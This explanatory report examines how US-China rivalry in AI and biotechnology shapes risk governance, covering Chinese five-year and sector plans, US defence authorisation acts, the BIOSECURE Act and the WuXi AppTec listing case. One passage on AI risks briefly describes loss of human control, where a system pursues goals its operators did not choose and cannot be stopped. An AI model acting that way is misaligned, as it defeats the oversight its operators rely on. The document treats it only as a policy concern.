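# US-China competition in AI and biotechnology and its effect on risk governance

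## What are the United States and China competing over, and why does it bear on safety?

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies, and both governments see artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology as sources of growth, military strength and independence from foreign suppliers. AI here mostly means general-purpose AI, models that can do a wide range of tasks. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that the US Congress created, describes biotechnology as "the design and engineering of biological systems" in *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?* In practice, it means using cells to make medicines, crops and materials, and rewriting genes. Since about 2015, each government has issued plans, laws and trade controls meant to overtake the other or to stop depending on it. The competition matters for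 safety because both technologies can do serious harm and, according to a common argument, a country afraid of losing will take less care.

### What each side hopes to gain

The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by promising "broad economic and military benefits" to whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem (quoted in Asia Times). Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, notes that the plan treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security. Chinese planners are about as ambitious. Their 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) sets out an "AI+" programme to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

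Analysts disagree about how much the two strategies differ. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is betting on having the most capable models, and China on putting cheaper, good-enough models to work everywhere. Chorzempa sees that contrast too, but he also finds striking similarities, since both governments describe AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to accelerate it, and favour open-source models despite the safety risks. Both governments' plans also address risk. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary of the US plan, lists model evaluations and biosecurity among the priorities. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, Chinese planners promise a risk management system covering the whole life of an AI product.

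Chinese planners explicitly call for "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and a better way for the armed forces to adopt civilian science. China's military is also actively seeking the most advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), as relayed by UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

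The US commission expects biotechnology to improve defence, supply chains, farming, health care and computing. Some of its examples are modest and practical. Shelf-stable synthetic blood would spare an army from refrigerating several blood types. Enzymes could extract rare earths from mining waste, which matters because China produces about 60 per cent of these minerals and processes as much as 90 per cent. Biomanufacturing could supply up to half of the drugs on the US list of essential medicines.

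Chinese planners list biomanufacturing with integrated circuits and machine tools among the fields where they will take "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs. They name gene and cell therapies, crop breeding, bioenergy and emergency vaccines. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology says Beijing seeks global economic and military supremacy, and raises the possibility of genetically enhanced soldiers. Its account deserves some caution because the commission was arguing for US investment, and its passage on soldiers relies on outside experts' interpretations of Chinese research into the genetics of intelligence. The plan's passages on biomanufacturing and life sciences mention no military use, although a public plan would be unlikely to disclose one.

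### Who acts

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Setting direction | President and White House; Congress, through laws, budgets and commissions | Communist Party leadership and State Council; the National People's Congress adopts plans and laws |
| Trade and investment controls | Commerce Department (exports), Treasury (outbound investment) | Ministry of Commerce, National Development and Reform Commission |
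| AI rules | Several federal agencies and the states | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |
| Medicines and biological research | Food and Drug Administration, National Institutes of Health | National Medical Products Administration, National Health Commission |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia; drug and biotechnology firms | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei; BGI (genomics), WuXi AppTec (contract research and manufacturing) |
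| Armed forces | Pentagon and the military services | People's Liberation Army, under the Central Military Commission |

Neither country is a single actor. UA.News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has criticised the Commerce Department for doing too little to stop the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University points out in the DigiChina collection that universities and state institutes make a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that Chinese companies often fail to adopt them. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, argues in the same collection that China's hierarchy can still align legislation, permits and local trials faster once its leaders decide that a sector is strategic. What one ministry or company does is therefore weak evidence of its country's aims.

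### Timeline

- **May 2015:** China's State Council issues Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for ten advanced sectors, including biopharmaceuticals.
- **July 2017:** The State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan, with world leadership as its goal for 2030.
- **November 2018:** The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announces the birth of the first gene-edited babies.
- **October 2020:** Chinese legislators pass a Biosecurity Law.
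- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a model close to the best American ones that anyone can download.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **December 2025:** President Trump signs a defence act containing the BIOSECURE Act, which limits federal dealings with designated biotechnology companies.
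- **March 2026:** The National People's Congress adopts the 15th Five-Year Plan, at a session that Janes dates to 5–12 March.
- **September 2026:** Trump and President Xi Jinping agree to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- **November 2026:** The Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips; days later Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year by the count of The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

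### Terms and risks

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos was one of them in the spring of 2026. JPMorganChase credits it with finding software weaknesses that the most advanced human experts had missed. The most capable models change over time, so a rule written for frontier models may cover different systems from one year to the next.

The developer of an *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek's R1, publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Once people have copied the model, the developer cannot recall it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*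 (2026), the International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, found that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace.

*Dual-use* technology has both civilian and military uses, or both helpful and harmful ones. An AI model that finds flaws in software lets defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. A DNA synthesiser can make genetic material for a vaccine or for part of a dangerous virus.

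*Risk governance* covers the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that limit harm from a technology, such as China's requirement that companies register certain algorithms with the authorities. A *safety constraint* is a narrower term for a rule or commitment that requires a developer or researcher to give up time, money or capability in order to lower risk. A DNA manufacturer accepts a safety constraint when it checks every order and turns some customers away. Governments can expand risk governance without constraining anybody, for example by opening a telephone line for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't slow developers down. An export ban reduces Nvidia's sales, but it is not a safety constraint because its main purpose is to deny computing power to a rival.

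One risk from AI is misuse. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). Another is accidents, such as when a system that a hospital or power company relies on fails in an unexpected way. The gravest risk is loss of human control, in which a system pursues goals its operators did not choose and they cannot stop it. Both presidents have addressed this last risk. Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that Xi and Trump had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should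 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Biotechnology laboratories in both countries have had accidents. In 2004 researchers at a Beijing virology institute caught SARS at work and passed it on, and in 2014 a US government laboratory in Atlanta may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. Biotechnology can also be misused deliberately, as when the Soviet Union ran an industrial-scale biological weapons programme during the Cold War. Unsafe treatments are another danger. In the best-known case, He Jiankui altered embryos to make the children resistant to infection, although scientists internationally had called for a pause on such work.

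### How the two technologies differ for a government

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can afford. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. A government that wants to slow, inspect or deny frontier AI can therefore focus on a few companies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission considers the gap in computing power between the two countries still significant and attributes it mainly to American export restrictions. Chinese companies have got around these restrictions by renting time on Nvidia chips in data centres in third countries, including Malaysia, a practice that the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule aims to stop. Open-weight release weakens control over frontier AI even more, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one.

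Biotechnology has no comparable bottleneck. Thousands of laboratories work in the field, and their tools keep getting cheaper. According to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, sequencing a human genome costs under $1,000, down from hundreds of millions of dollars in the early 2000s, and a DNA synthesiser costs tens of thousands of dollars. A safety rule has to cover either every one of these laboratories or the suppliers who sell to them.

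In both the United States and China, a new drug must be tested on volunteers and approved by a regulator before it can be sold, so a company that skips the safety work usually can't sell its drug. Both countries built these systems long before the present rivalry. AI has no long-established equivalent, so its safety depends more on what developers choose to do and on rules that governments are still writing.

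The two countries also depend on each other more closely in medicine. The law firm Steptoe cites a May 2024 survey in which 79 per cent of US biotechnology firms were working with contract manufacturers based in China. It also counts 14 licensing deals, worth $18.3 billion, that US firms signed in 2025 for drugs developed by Chinese companies. An American company loses revenue if Washington blocks a chip sale, but patients may go without treatment if it removes a Chinese manufacturer from the drug supply before a replacement is ready.

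The boundary between AI and biotechnology is blurring. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is AI applied to biology, and a model that helps design proteins raises questions from both fields. Comparing the fields is still informative, because the same rivalry acts on both, but they have very different bottlenecks and are regulated differently. If safety constraints weaken in AI while they hold in medicine, rivalry alone cannot explain the weakening.

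### Telling a cause from a stated reason

Competition could affect safety through money, people, and the willingness to accept constraints. Subsidies, procurement and investment bans help determine which projects go ahead, including whether safety research does. Visas, investigations and recruitment schemes influence where scientists work and whether they can discuss a hazard with colleagues in the other country. The most direct effect is on the willingness to accept constraints, which is the core of what writers on the subject call *race dynamics*, the pressure to move faster or take more risk because a rival might get there first.

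It is also the hardest to establish. An official who dislikes regulation for reasons of ideology, cost or lobbying can cite China at no expense, so the citation proves little. Four questions help to separate a cause from a justification:

1. Did the change follow something the rival did, or did the same people want it beforehand?
2. Did governments or companies with less at stake in the rivalry make the same change? Comparing the United States with China will not settle this, since both are in the contest. Third countries, earlier years and other technologies make better comparisons.
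3. Would domestic politics, commercial pressure or a shortage of money have produced the change anyway?
4. Do internal records, or sacrifices that the decision-makers made, show that the rival weighed with them?

A case outside safety policy shows how to apply these questions. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina collection that US chip controls are pushing Chinese planners to get more out of the computing hardware they already have, by pooling data centres nationally and moving organisations onto public clouds. These measures do respond to the shortage that the controls create. But Beijing launched its programme for steering computing work to data centres in the west of the country in February 2022, eight months before the main chip controls. Schaefer also describes a domestic motive. Local governments had been building data centres without regard to demand,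 and only about 28 per cent of Chinese organisations' computing ran on the cloud, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. The controls probably strengthened a policy that already existed, rather than causing it.

*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. It is unclear from this episode alone whether fear of China was the main reason for Trump's position. If it were, one would expect the position to soften as relations warmed, and the two leaders were conspicuously friendly that day. But the two countries were still rivals, and the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules the same week.

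The questions have to cover effects in both directions, because rivalry can also add constraints. Suspicion of Chinese laboratories might lead Congress to restrict dangerous research that it would otherwise have left alone, and Chinese leaders worried about relying on foreign models might demand more testing of them. Rivalry can also keep legislators from proposing a rule at all, because they assume others will object that it would help China get ahead. This effect is the easiest to miss because it leaves almost no trace.

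## What do China's industrial plans aim for?

China's leaders publish their economic aims as plans. *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) dates the first five-year plan to 1953. The State Council (China's cabinet) and its ministries also write plans for single sectors and technologies. Each plan is partly an instruction to officials and partly publicity, so its targets are good evidence of what Beijing wants people to work towards but weak evidence of what they will achieve.

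### Made in China 2025

*Made in China 2025* (2015) is the State Council's plan for the first ten years of an effort to make China a world-leading manufacturing power by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. The council called Chinese manufacturing "large but not strong". China manufactured more than any other country, but its factories depended heavily on foreigners for core technologies and high-end equipment. The council also complained of a "two-way squeeze" from rich countries rebuilding their industries after the financial crisis and poorer ones competing for lower-cost work.

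A blog post on the official notice, *Made in China Initiative 2025* (2025), lists the ten priority sectors:

- biomedicine and medical devices
- information technology
- robots and computer-controlled machine tools
- aerospace
- advanced ships and offshore engineering
- trains and other rail equipment
- new-energy (mainly electric) and fuel-saving vehicles
- electrical power equipment
- farm machinery
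- new materials

The State Council's 2015 manufacturing plan listed biomedicine as one of its ten sectors. It did not list AI, although the State Council expected "smart manufacturing" to change how factories worked. Zhao (2015), in *China unveils ambitious plans to upgrade manufacturing power*, reported that the government would support the ten sectors with special funding and tax incentives.

The best-known target was for Chinese producers to supply 70 per cent of core basic components and key basic materials by 2025, with a milestone of 40 per cent in 2020, according to FAB·BOOK's *The plan that lost its name, kept its budget*, an online account of the plan. These figures covered the parts and materials that go into other products, such as bearings and specialty alloys, so a Chinese company could sell a finished machine and still miss the target.

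Foreign governments saw the targets as an attempt to push their companies out of the Chinese market, and the Trump administration cited the plan when it imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. Chinese officials then stopped using the plan's name. CKGSB's *Made in China 2025*, an article from a Chinese business school, attributes the term's declining use to international pushback, and FAB·BOOK dates its disappearance from official speeches to 2018. The policy itself continued. It also predated the dispute. According to CKGSB, Beijing's 2006 science plan already aimed to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

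The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China's ten-year review, *Made in China 2025*, asks whether a newer slogan, "new productive forces", repackages the old plan. The sector lists suggest that it largely does. The five-year plan adopted in March 2026, in EUCLERA's translation, names eight strategic emerging industries, at least six of which were priorities in 2015: information technology, new materials, new-energy vehicles, robotics, biopharmaceuticals and aerospace. American objections led Beijing to rename its policy, but there is little sign that they changed its aims.

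The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025*, a 2025 evaluation of the plan's ten sectors, found that China had met or exceeded many of its very ambitious targets for global market share, local sourcing and technology. FAB·BOOK, a less authoritative source, concludes that China missed the 70 per cent target. Both can be right, because a country can succeed in many individual sectors and still import too many basic parts to meet that target. The commission advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China, which gives it some reason to stress Chinese strength. It is also harder to show how many of these outcomes the plan caused than to show that they occurred. CKGSB lists overcapacity in some sectors, protectionism and trade friction among the plan's drawbacks.

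### The New Generation AI Development Plan

AI got its own national plan in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and observes that the major developed countries were already making it a national strategy. It set goals for three dates:

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law, ethics and safety |
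|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws and regulations; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms |

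The plan predicts that AI will disrupt employment, violate privacy and strain international norms. It calls on officials to prevent such harm in advance and keep the technology "safe, reliable, and controllable". Regulators acted on the governance goals in the last column, issuing binding rules on algorithms and generative AI before the 2025 deadline. Accounts that treat the plan as a bid for dominance usually leave out these goals and quote only the 2030 technology goal.

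The plan's safety goals call for caution because it sets numerical targets for the size of the industry but none for safety, which makes it easier to tell when officials have missed an industrial goal than a safety goal. The plan also treats political stability as part of safety. It promotes AI that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help to keep order. A government can want controllable AI for that purpose without wanting the testing that would catch a dangerous model.

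Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The State Council accepted their leading role and made it a principle that companies should choose the technical path and set product standards. China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents, but the State Council acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that its supply of top researchers was "far from meeting demand".

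### From the bioeconomy plan to the 2026 five-year plan

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning body, issued a comparable plan for biotechnology in May 2022. Caixin's *China Launches First ‘Bioeconomy’ Five-Year Plan* (2022) reports that the plan sets a goal of 22 trillion yuan ($3.3 trillion) for the sector and calls for more companies with revenues above 10 billion yuan. That goal is more than four times the 2025 target for AI-related industries, but the two figures measure different things. DCZ, a Sino-German agricultural centre, explains that the bioeconomy includes food, animal feed and energy made from biological resources, so much of it is farming.

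Self-reliance is central to China's bioeconomy plan as well. The UN Environment Programme's summary, *14th Five-Year Plan for Bioeconomy Development*, describes self-reliance as a goal in four areas, including bio-agriculture and bioenergy. MERICS, a German research institute on China, thought at the time that Beijing intended to withhold authorisation from foreign mRNA Covid vaccines until a Chinese one was ready. If so, officials were willing to delay a medical benefit to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. China Daily's *Bioeconomy prominent on growth agenda* (2022) quotes officials and experts who listed preventing and controlling biosecurity risks among the plan's purposes, alongside health care and growth.

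The AI Plus initiative followed in August 2025. In *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), China's State Council set its main targets for the use of AI. It wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The council set no date for overtaking any other country and did not name the United States. It treated biotechnology mostly as a field for applying AI, for example in biomanufacturing and crop breeding.

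It also told officials to guard against AI models that invent answers, show bias or reason in ways nobody can inspect. They are to set up systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, under an approach that the council calls "inclusive and prudent". The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, covers protection from both accidents and deliberate harm, according to a translators' note in *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A clause about *anquan* may therefore refer to hackers rather than unreliable models.

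A ministry that must meet an adoption target, such as getting AI into 90% of devices by 2030, has a reason to approve products quickly, even if it does not care who trains the most capable model. It also has a reason to prevent public product failures, because people who distrust AI will not use it.

China's five-year plan, adopted in March 2026, covers both AI and biotechnology. On AI, it calls for high-performance chips, very large computing clusters (still at the feasibility-study stage) and "pathways towards general AI". Its frontier research topics include interpretability, the effort to understand how a model reaches its outputs. In biotechnology, it calls for work on gene editing, organ manufacturing and the synthesis of artificial living systems. It also calls for strengthening three existing tools for regulating AI: algorithm registration, transparency requirements and security assessments.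 The wording on biotechnology is firmer, and promises to "strictly regulate" both research and application. That promise is a single sentence in a section on food and drug safety and gives no details, but it is consistent with China having an established drug regulator and a recent scandal over gene-edited babies.

In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun says the mood among Chinese science policymakers has changed from five years earlier, when it was still "we don't want to be too far behind the US". Harris finds the plan's framework strong in some respects but "frail, even non-existent" in others.

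### How a central target becomes local action

The Communist Party's Central Committee writes guidelines for each five-year plan, the State Council's planners turn them into a full outline, and the National People's Congress adopts it. Ministries then carry out the plan. For example, an appendix to the State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016) names the ministries responsible for each technology. Ministries also followed the 2017 AI plan with plans of their own. Within five months, the industry ministry had a three-year action plan with concrete metrics, which is available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*. The education ministry wrote another for universities, according to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*.

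AI Plus has produced a similar set of plans, with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) as overall coordinator. The industrial plan calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to copy. The NDRC's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), written with the National Energy Administration, covers energy, and CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* covers schools. SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up* counts 109 major projects in the 2026 five-year plan, including 28 for new industries, frontier technology and the laboratories that support them.

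Provinces, cities and counties also write their own plans. A province must submit its draft to the central planners, who check that it fits the national plan, and the province then guides the cities and counties below it. Sichuan had published its outline by mid-April 2026, a month after the national plan. GMT8 Press' *Sichuan* (2026) lists nuclear medicine alongside AI, advanced materials and new energy storage among the province's fields for major projects, which shows how a province fits local priorities into a national programme.

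These plans get much of their force from their effect on officials' careers. The Party appoints and promotes local leaders, assesses their performance, and requires every region to report its progress to the Central Committee. The 2026 plan gives some targets more weight than others. Its 20 headline indicators are either "binding", meaning that planners assign responsibility for them to particular bodies, or "anticipatory", meaning that planners promote them through favourable policy. Grain capacity, air quality and carbon emissions are binding. The growth of research spending (above 7 per cent a year) and the digital economy's share of output (12.5 per cent by 2030, up from 10.5) are anticipatory. None of the 20 indicators measures the safety of AI or of biological laboratories.

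Local leaders still chase fashionable industries, because a new data centre or biotechnology park brings investment and attention. This can lead to waste, as when local governments built data centres without regard to demand. The 2026 plan aims to curb "vicious competition" between producers and warns against redundant planning, evidently with this problem in mind.

The state also acts directly, through laboratories, investment and purchases. National laboratories lead the largest research tasks, and a wider network of "key laboratories" supports them. For some problems, officials hold open competitions or fund rival teams in parallel, and they are considering prizes and payment after delivery. State-backed guidance funds supply capital, and government buyers later provide early demand. The 2026 plan calls for these buyers to purchase more domestically developed products and includes a policy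 to help new equipment find its first customers.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies, recurs throughout its industrial plans. In 2017 the State Council wanted the civilian and military sides to exchange AI results and to jointly build and share research resources. The 2026 plan has a chapter on the same idea, under the name "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". It calls for joint planning, compatible standards, and major infrastructure that meets defence requirements.

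Many US officials assume that China's policy of sharing civilian technology with the military works well, so that the armed forces can obtain whatever a Chinese company or university develops. If so, a laboratory's civilian status offers little reassurance, and a foreign scientist who helps it make a model more reliable may also be helping the military. Sceptics think leaders keep relaunching the policy because it keeps falling short. State-owned arms makers want to protect their contracts, security clearances are slow, and a private company with foreign customers risks US sanctions if it works for the military.

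The plans leave no doubt that China intends its military to use civilian technology. They also give the sceptics some support. In 2026, nine years after the AI plan, planners were still asking for better channels through which the military could adopt civilian science and for the armed forces to report their needs properly, both of which are basic parts of the system. The instructions could equally mean that leaders are extending something that already works in places. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported in 2026 that the military had sought Nvidia chips, which also supports both readings. The armed forces clearly want civilian technology, but they were seeking an American product, presumably because China's own civilian industry had nothing as good. Procurement records would be better evidence than plans because they show who sells to the military.

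### Dominance or catching up?

Many passages in the plans support reading them as a bid for dominance. The 2017 plan aims for a "first-mover advantage" and the "commanding heights of AI technology". Made in China 2025 came with targets for global market share, which a country worried only about its own supplies would not need. The 2026 plan aims for "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields".

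The other reading is that China is catching up and trying to depend less on other countries. It is based on parts of the plans that foreign readers tend to skip. The 2015 plan opens with a list of China's weaknesses, and the 2017 plan contains another. China aimed to reduce its foreign dependence before the recent technology controls, though the controls have made this more urgent. In 2026 the planners still reserved their "unconventional measures" for fields such as chips, machine tools and basic software, where Chinese companies lag or rely on imports.

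The evidence that China aims to catch up was stronger in 2015 than it is now, and it is stronger for chips than for industries where China already sells to the world. The clearest test would be whether officials keep expanding capacity once they can meet domestic demand, because a government that wanted only self-reliance could stop there. Overcapacity suggests that many kept expanding, but local leaders competing for investment would have overbuilt whatever Beijing intended. The motive may matter little to foreign companies. The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, advises them in *A Scorecard for Made in China 2025* (2025) to expect tariffs, export controls and investment restrictions to continue, because the US and Chinese governments are focused on the same sectors.

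The AI safety rules China would accept depend on what its planners mainly want. If they mainly want to be first in AI by 2030, they will resist any rule that slows their best developers, unless Americans face the same rule. If they mainly fear being cut off from foreign technology, they could accept strict testing at home and would object chiefly to safety arrangements that gave foreigners control over chips or models. The second motive leaves more room for agreement, though each new US export control makes that fear more reasonable.

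## What do the US defence authorisation acts do?

Congress has put much of its technology policy towards China into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises military spending. The United States has no equivalent of China's five-year plans. Each NDAA is named after a fiscal year, which starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year. The fiscal 2019 act became law in August 2018, and Congress was still finishing the fiscal 2027 act in early December 2026.

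### Why technology policy travels in the defence bill

Most bills in Congress never reach a final vote, but the NDAA has passed every year for half a century, according to Maggie Eastland, a reporter who covered the 2026 negotiations. Few members want to vote against a bill that contains a pay rise for soldiers. Presidents have vetoed the bill for six fiscal years since 1977, but a defence act still became law for each of those years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

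Members of Congress try to attach bills that might stall on their own to the defence authorisation act, even when the subject isn't military. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported an extension for the Export-Import Bank, a measure against organised shoplifting and cargo theft, and the renewal of a law on sharing information about cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House also arranged for an elections bill to accompany its version of the act.

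A measure that passes one chamber can still be left out of the final act. The House and Senate each write a version, and a small group of leaders then negotiates a single text, with the consent of the committee chairs whose subjects it touches. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Negotiators left it out of the final act after lobbying that, according to Eastland, Nvidia led and the White House backed. These negotiations are private, so the public often learns about them only from unnamed participants.

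### The acts for fiscal 2019, 2021 and 2022

The fiscal 2019 act gave the government its two main legal tools for controlling the flow of technology. One, the Export Control Reform Act, gave the Commerce Department permanent authority to license exports of dual-use goods. The previous law had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had since used emergency powers to keep the controls going. The Commerce Department used the new authority for its October 2022 restrictions on AI chips.

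The other tool is a reform of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that the Treasury chairs. The committee had mostly reviewed deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American company. It can now also review smaller stakes in companies that develop critical technology or hold sensitive personal data, including genetic data. Congress passed both laws mainly because of worry about China, although neither is limited to China.

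The same act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021 that the United States was unprepared to compete with China in AI. The commission also urged the government to declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

Some of the act's restrictions have taken years to have much effect. The act required defence suppliers to stop using certain Chinese materials, including rare earths and tungsten. RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article in favour of such bans, says that suppliers have sought delays and waivers since 2019 instead of investing in alternatives. Further bans, including one on Chinese printed circuit boards, begin on 1 January 2027.

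Section 1260H of the fiscal 2021 act requires the Pentagon to publish a list, at least once a year until the end of 2030, of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. At first, being listed mainly hurt a company's reputation. The fiscal 2024 act bars the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies from 30 June 2026, and from buying their products indirectly a year later.

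The fiscal 2021 act also contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and authorised money for research institutes. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. The agency published the framework in January 2023, and companies can choose whether to use it.

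The fiscal 2022 act set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), made up of members of Congress and outside experts. The commission reported in April 2025 that China was rapidly approaching dominance in biotechnology after prioritising it for 20 years. It thought the United States had about three years to respond. It recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years, simplifying the regulation of biotechnology products, and banning companies that work for national security agencies from using dangerous Chinese suppliers.

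China's progress in developing new drugs is well documented, but the three-year deadline is the commissioners' judgement and nobody can measure it. The commission asked Congress to promote safe and secure research, but most of its proposals were about money, supply chains and speed.

### The BIOSECURE Act

Congress adopted a broader form of the commission's idea about suppliers in section 851 of the fiscal 2026 act, known as the BIOSECURE Act. Its history shows why members use the defence bill. In 2024 the House passed a separate bill that named five companies, including WuXi AppTec, but the Senate never voted on it. The version that became law in December 2025 names no companies and relies instead on two lists, the Pentagon's section 1260H list and a new one from the White House Office of Management and Budget.

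According to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), a legal analysis of the new rules, federal agencies may not buy equipment or services from a biotechnology company on either list once the bans start. Agencies also may not hire a contractor that uses them to carry out a federal contract, or pay for their use through grants and loans. The ban on contractors applies if a contractor knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, that the work will require a listed company's products. Agencies can get a waiver for up to a year, with one extension of 180 days.

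American drug makers can keep working with a listed company on products unrelated to federal contracts or grants. The act also preserves their eligibility for Medicare Part B and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. It could still affect work beyond federal contracts and grants, because a drug maker may prefer to use one supplier for everything rather than run separate supply chains for its federal and private customers.

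The fiscal 2026 act also wrote limits on American investment in Chinese technology into law. In October 2026, the Treasury proposed extending those limits to biotechnology.

### A worked example: WuXi AppTec

WuXi AppTec is a Chinese company that tests, develops and manufactures drugs for other companies. It earned about 65 per cent of its 2023 revenue from American customers. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added it to the section 1260H list, along with 64 other companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon justified listing WuXi AppTec by saying that a Chinese state body indirectly owned part of the company, and that the company had indirect ties to China's defence industry regulator and armed forces.

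WuXi AppTec denied this and sued three days later. On 7 August a federal judge in Washington granted a preliminary injunction, comparing the listing to "a scarlet letter". The judge found that the company would probably win its claim and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The claim rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give adequate reasons and evidence for their decisions. The Pentagon took WuXi AppTec off the list in a notice that became public on 9 November.

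WuXi AppTec may not stay off the Pentagon's list. The injunction lasts only while the case continues, and the Pentagon can list the company again on other grounds. It did this in October 2024, when it removed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, and immediately relisted it with new evidence. Hesai then lost its court challenge. The WuXi AppTec ruling is therefore evidence that the Pentagon had made a poor case, but a better one may exist.

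The second list is a separate risk. The Office of Management and Budget must publish its first BIOSECURE list by 18 December 2026, and the Pentagon helps choose the names. In early December it was still possible that WuXi AppTec would be on it. Being listed would renew the threat of lost federal business that the company had just escaped. If the agencies use all the time the law allows, Legal 500 expects the bans to start in mid to late 2028, with existing arrangements protected until about 2033.

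Congress allowed so much time because American drug makers would struggle to replace Chinese suppliers. The evidence comes mainly from the 2024 survey in which 79 per cent of companies were working with Chinese manufacturers. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the industry's trade association, surveyed 124 companies and also asked how long a change of supplier would take:

| Finding | Share of companies |
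|---|---|
| Said changing suppliers for preclinical and clinical work could take six months to six years | 85% |
| Said moving production of drugs already on sale could take two to eight years | 52% |

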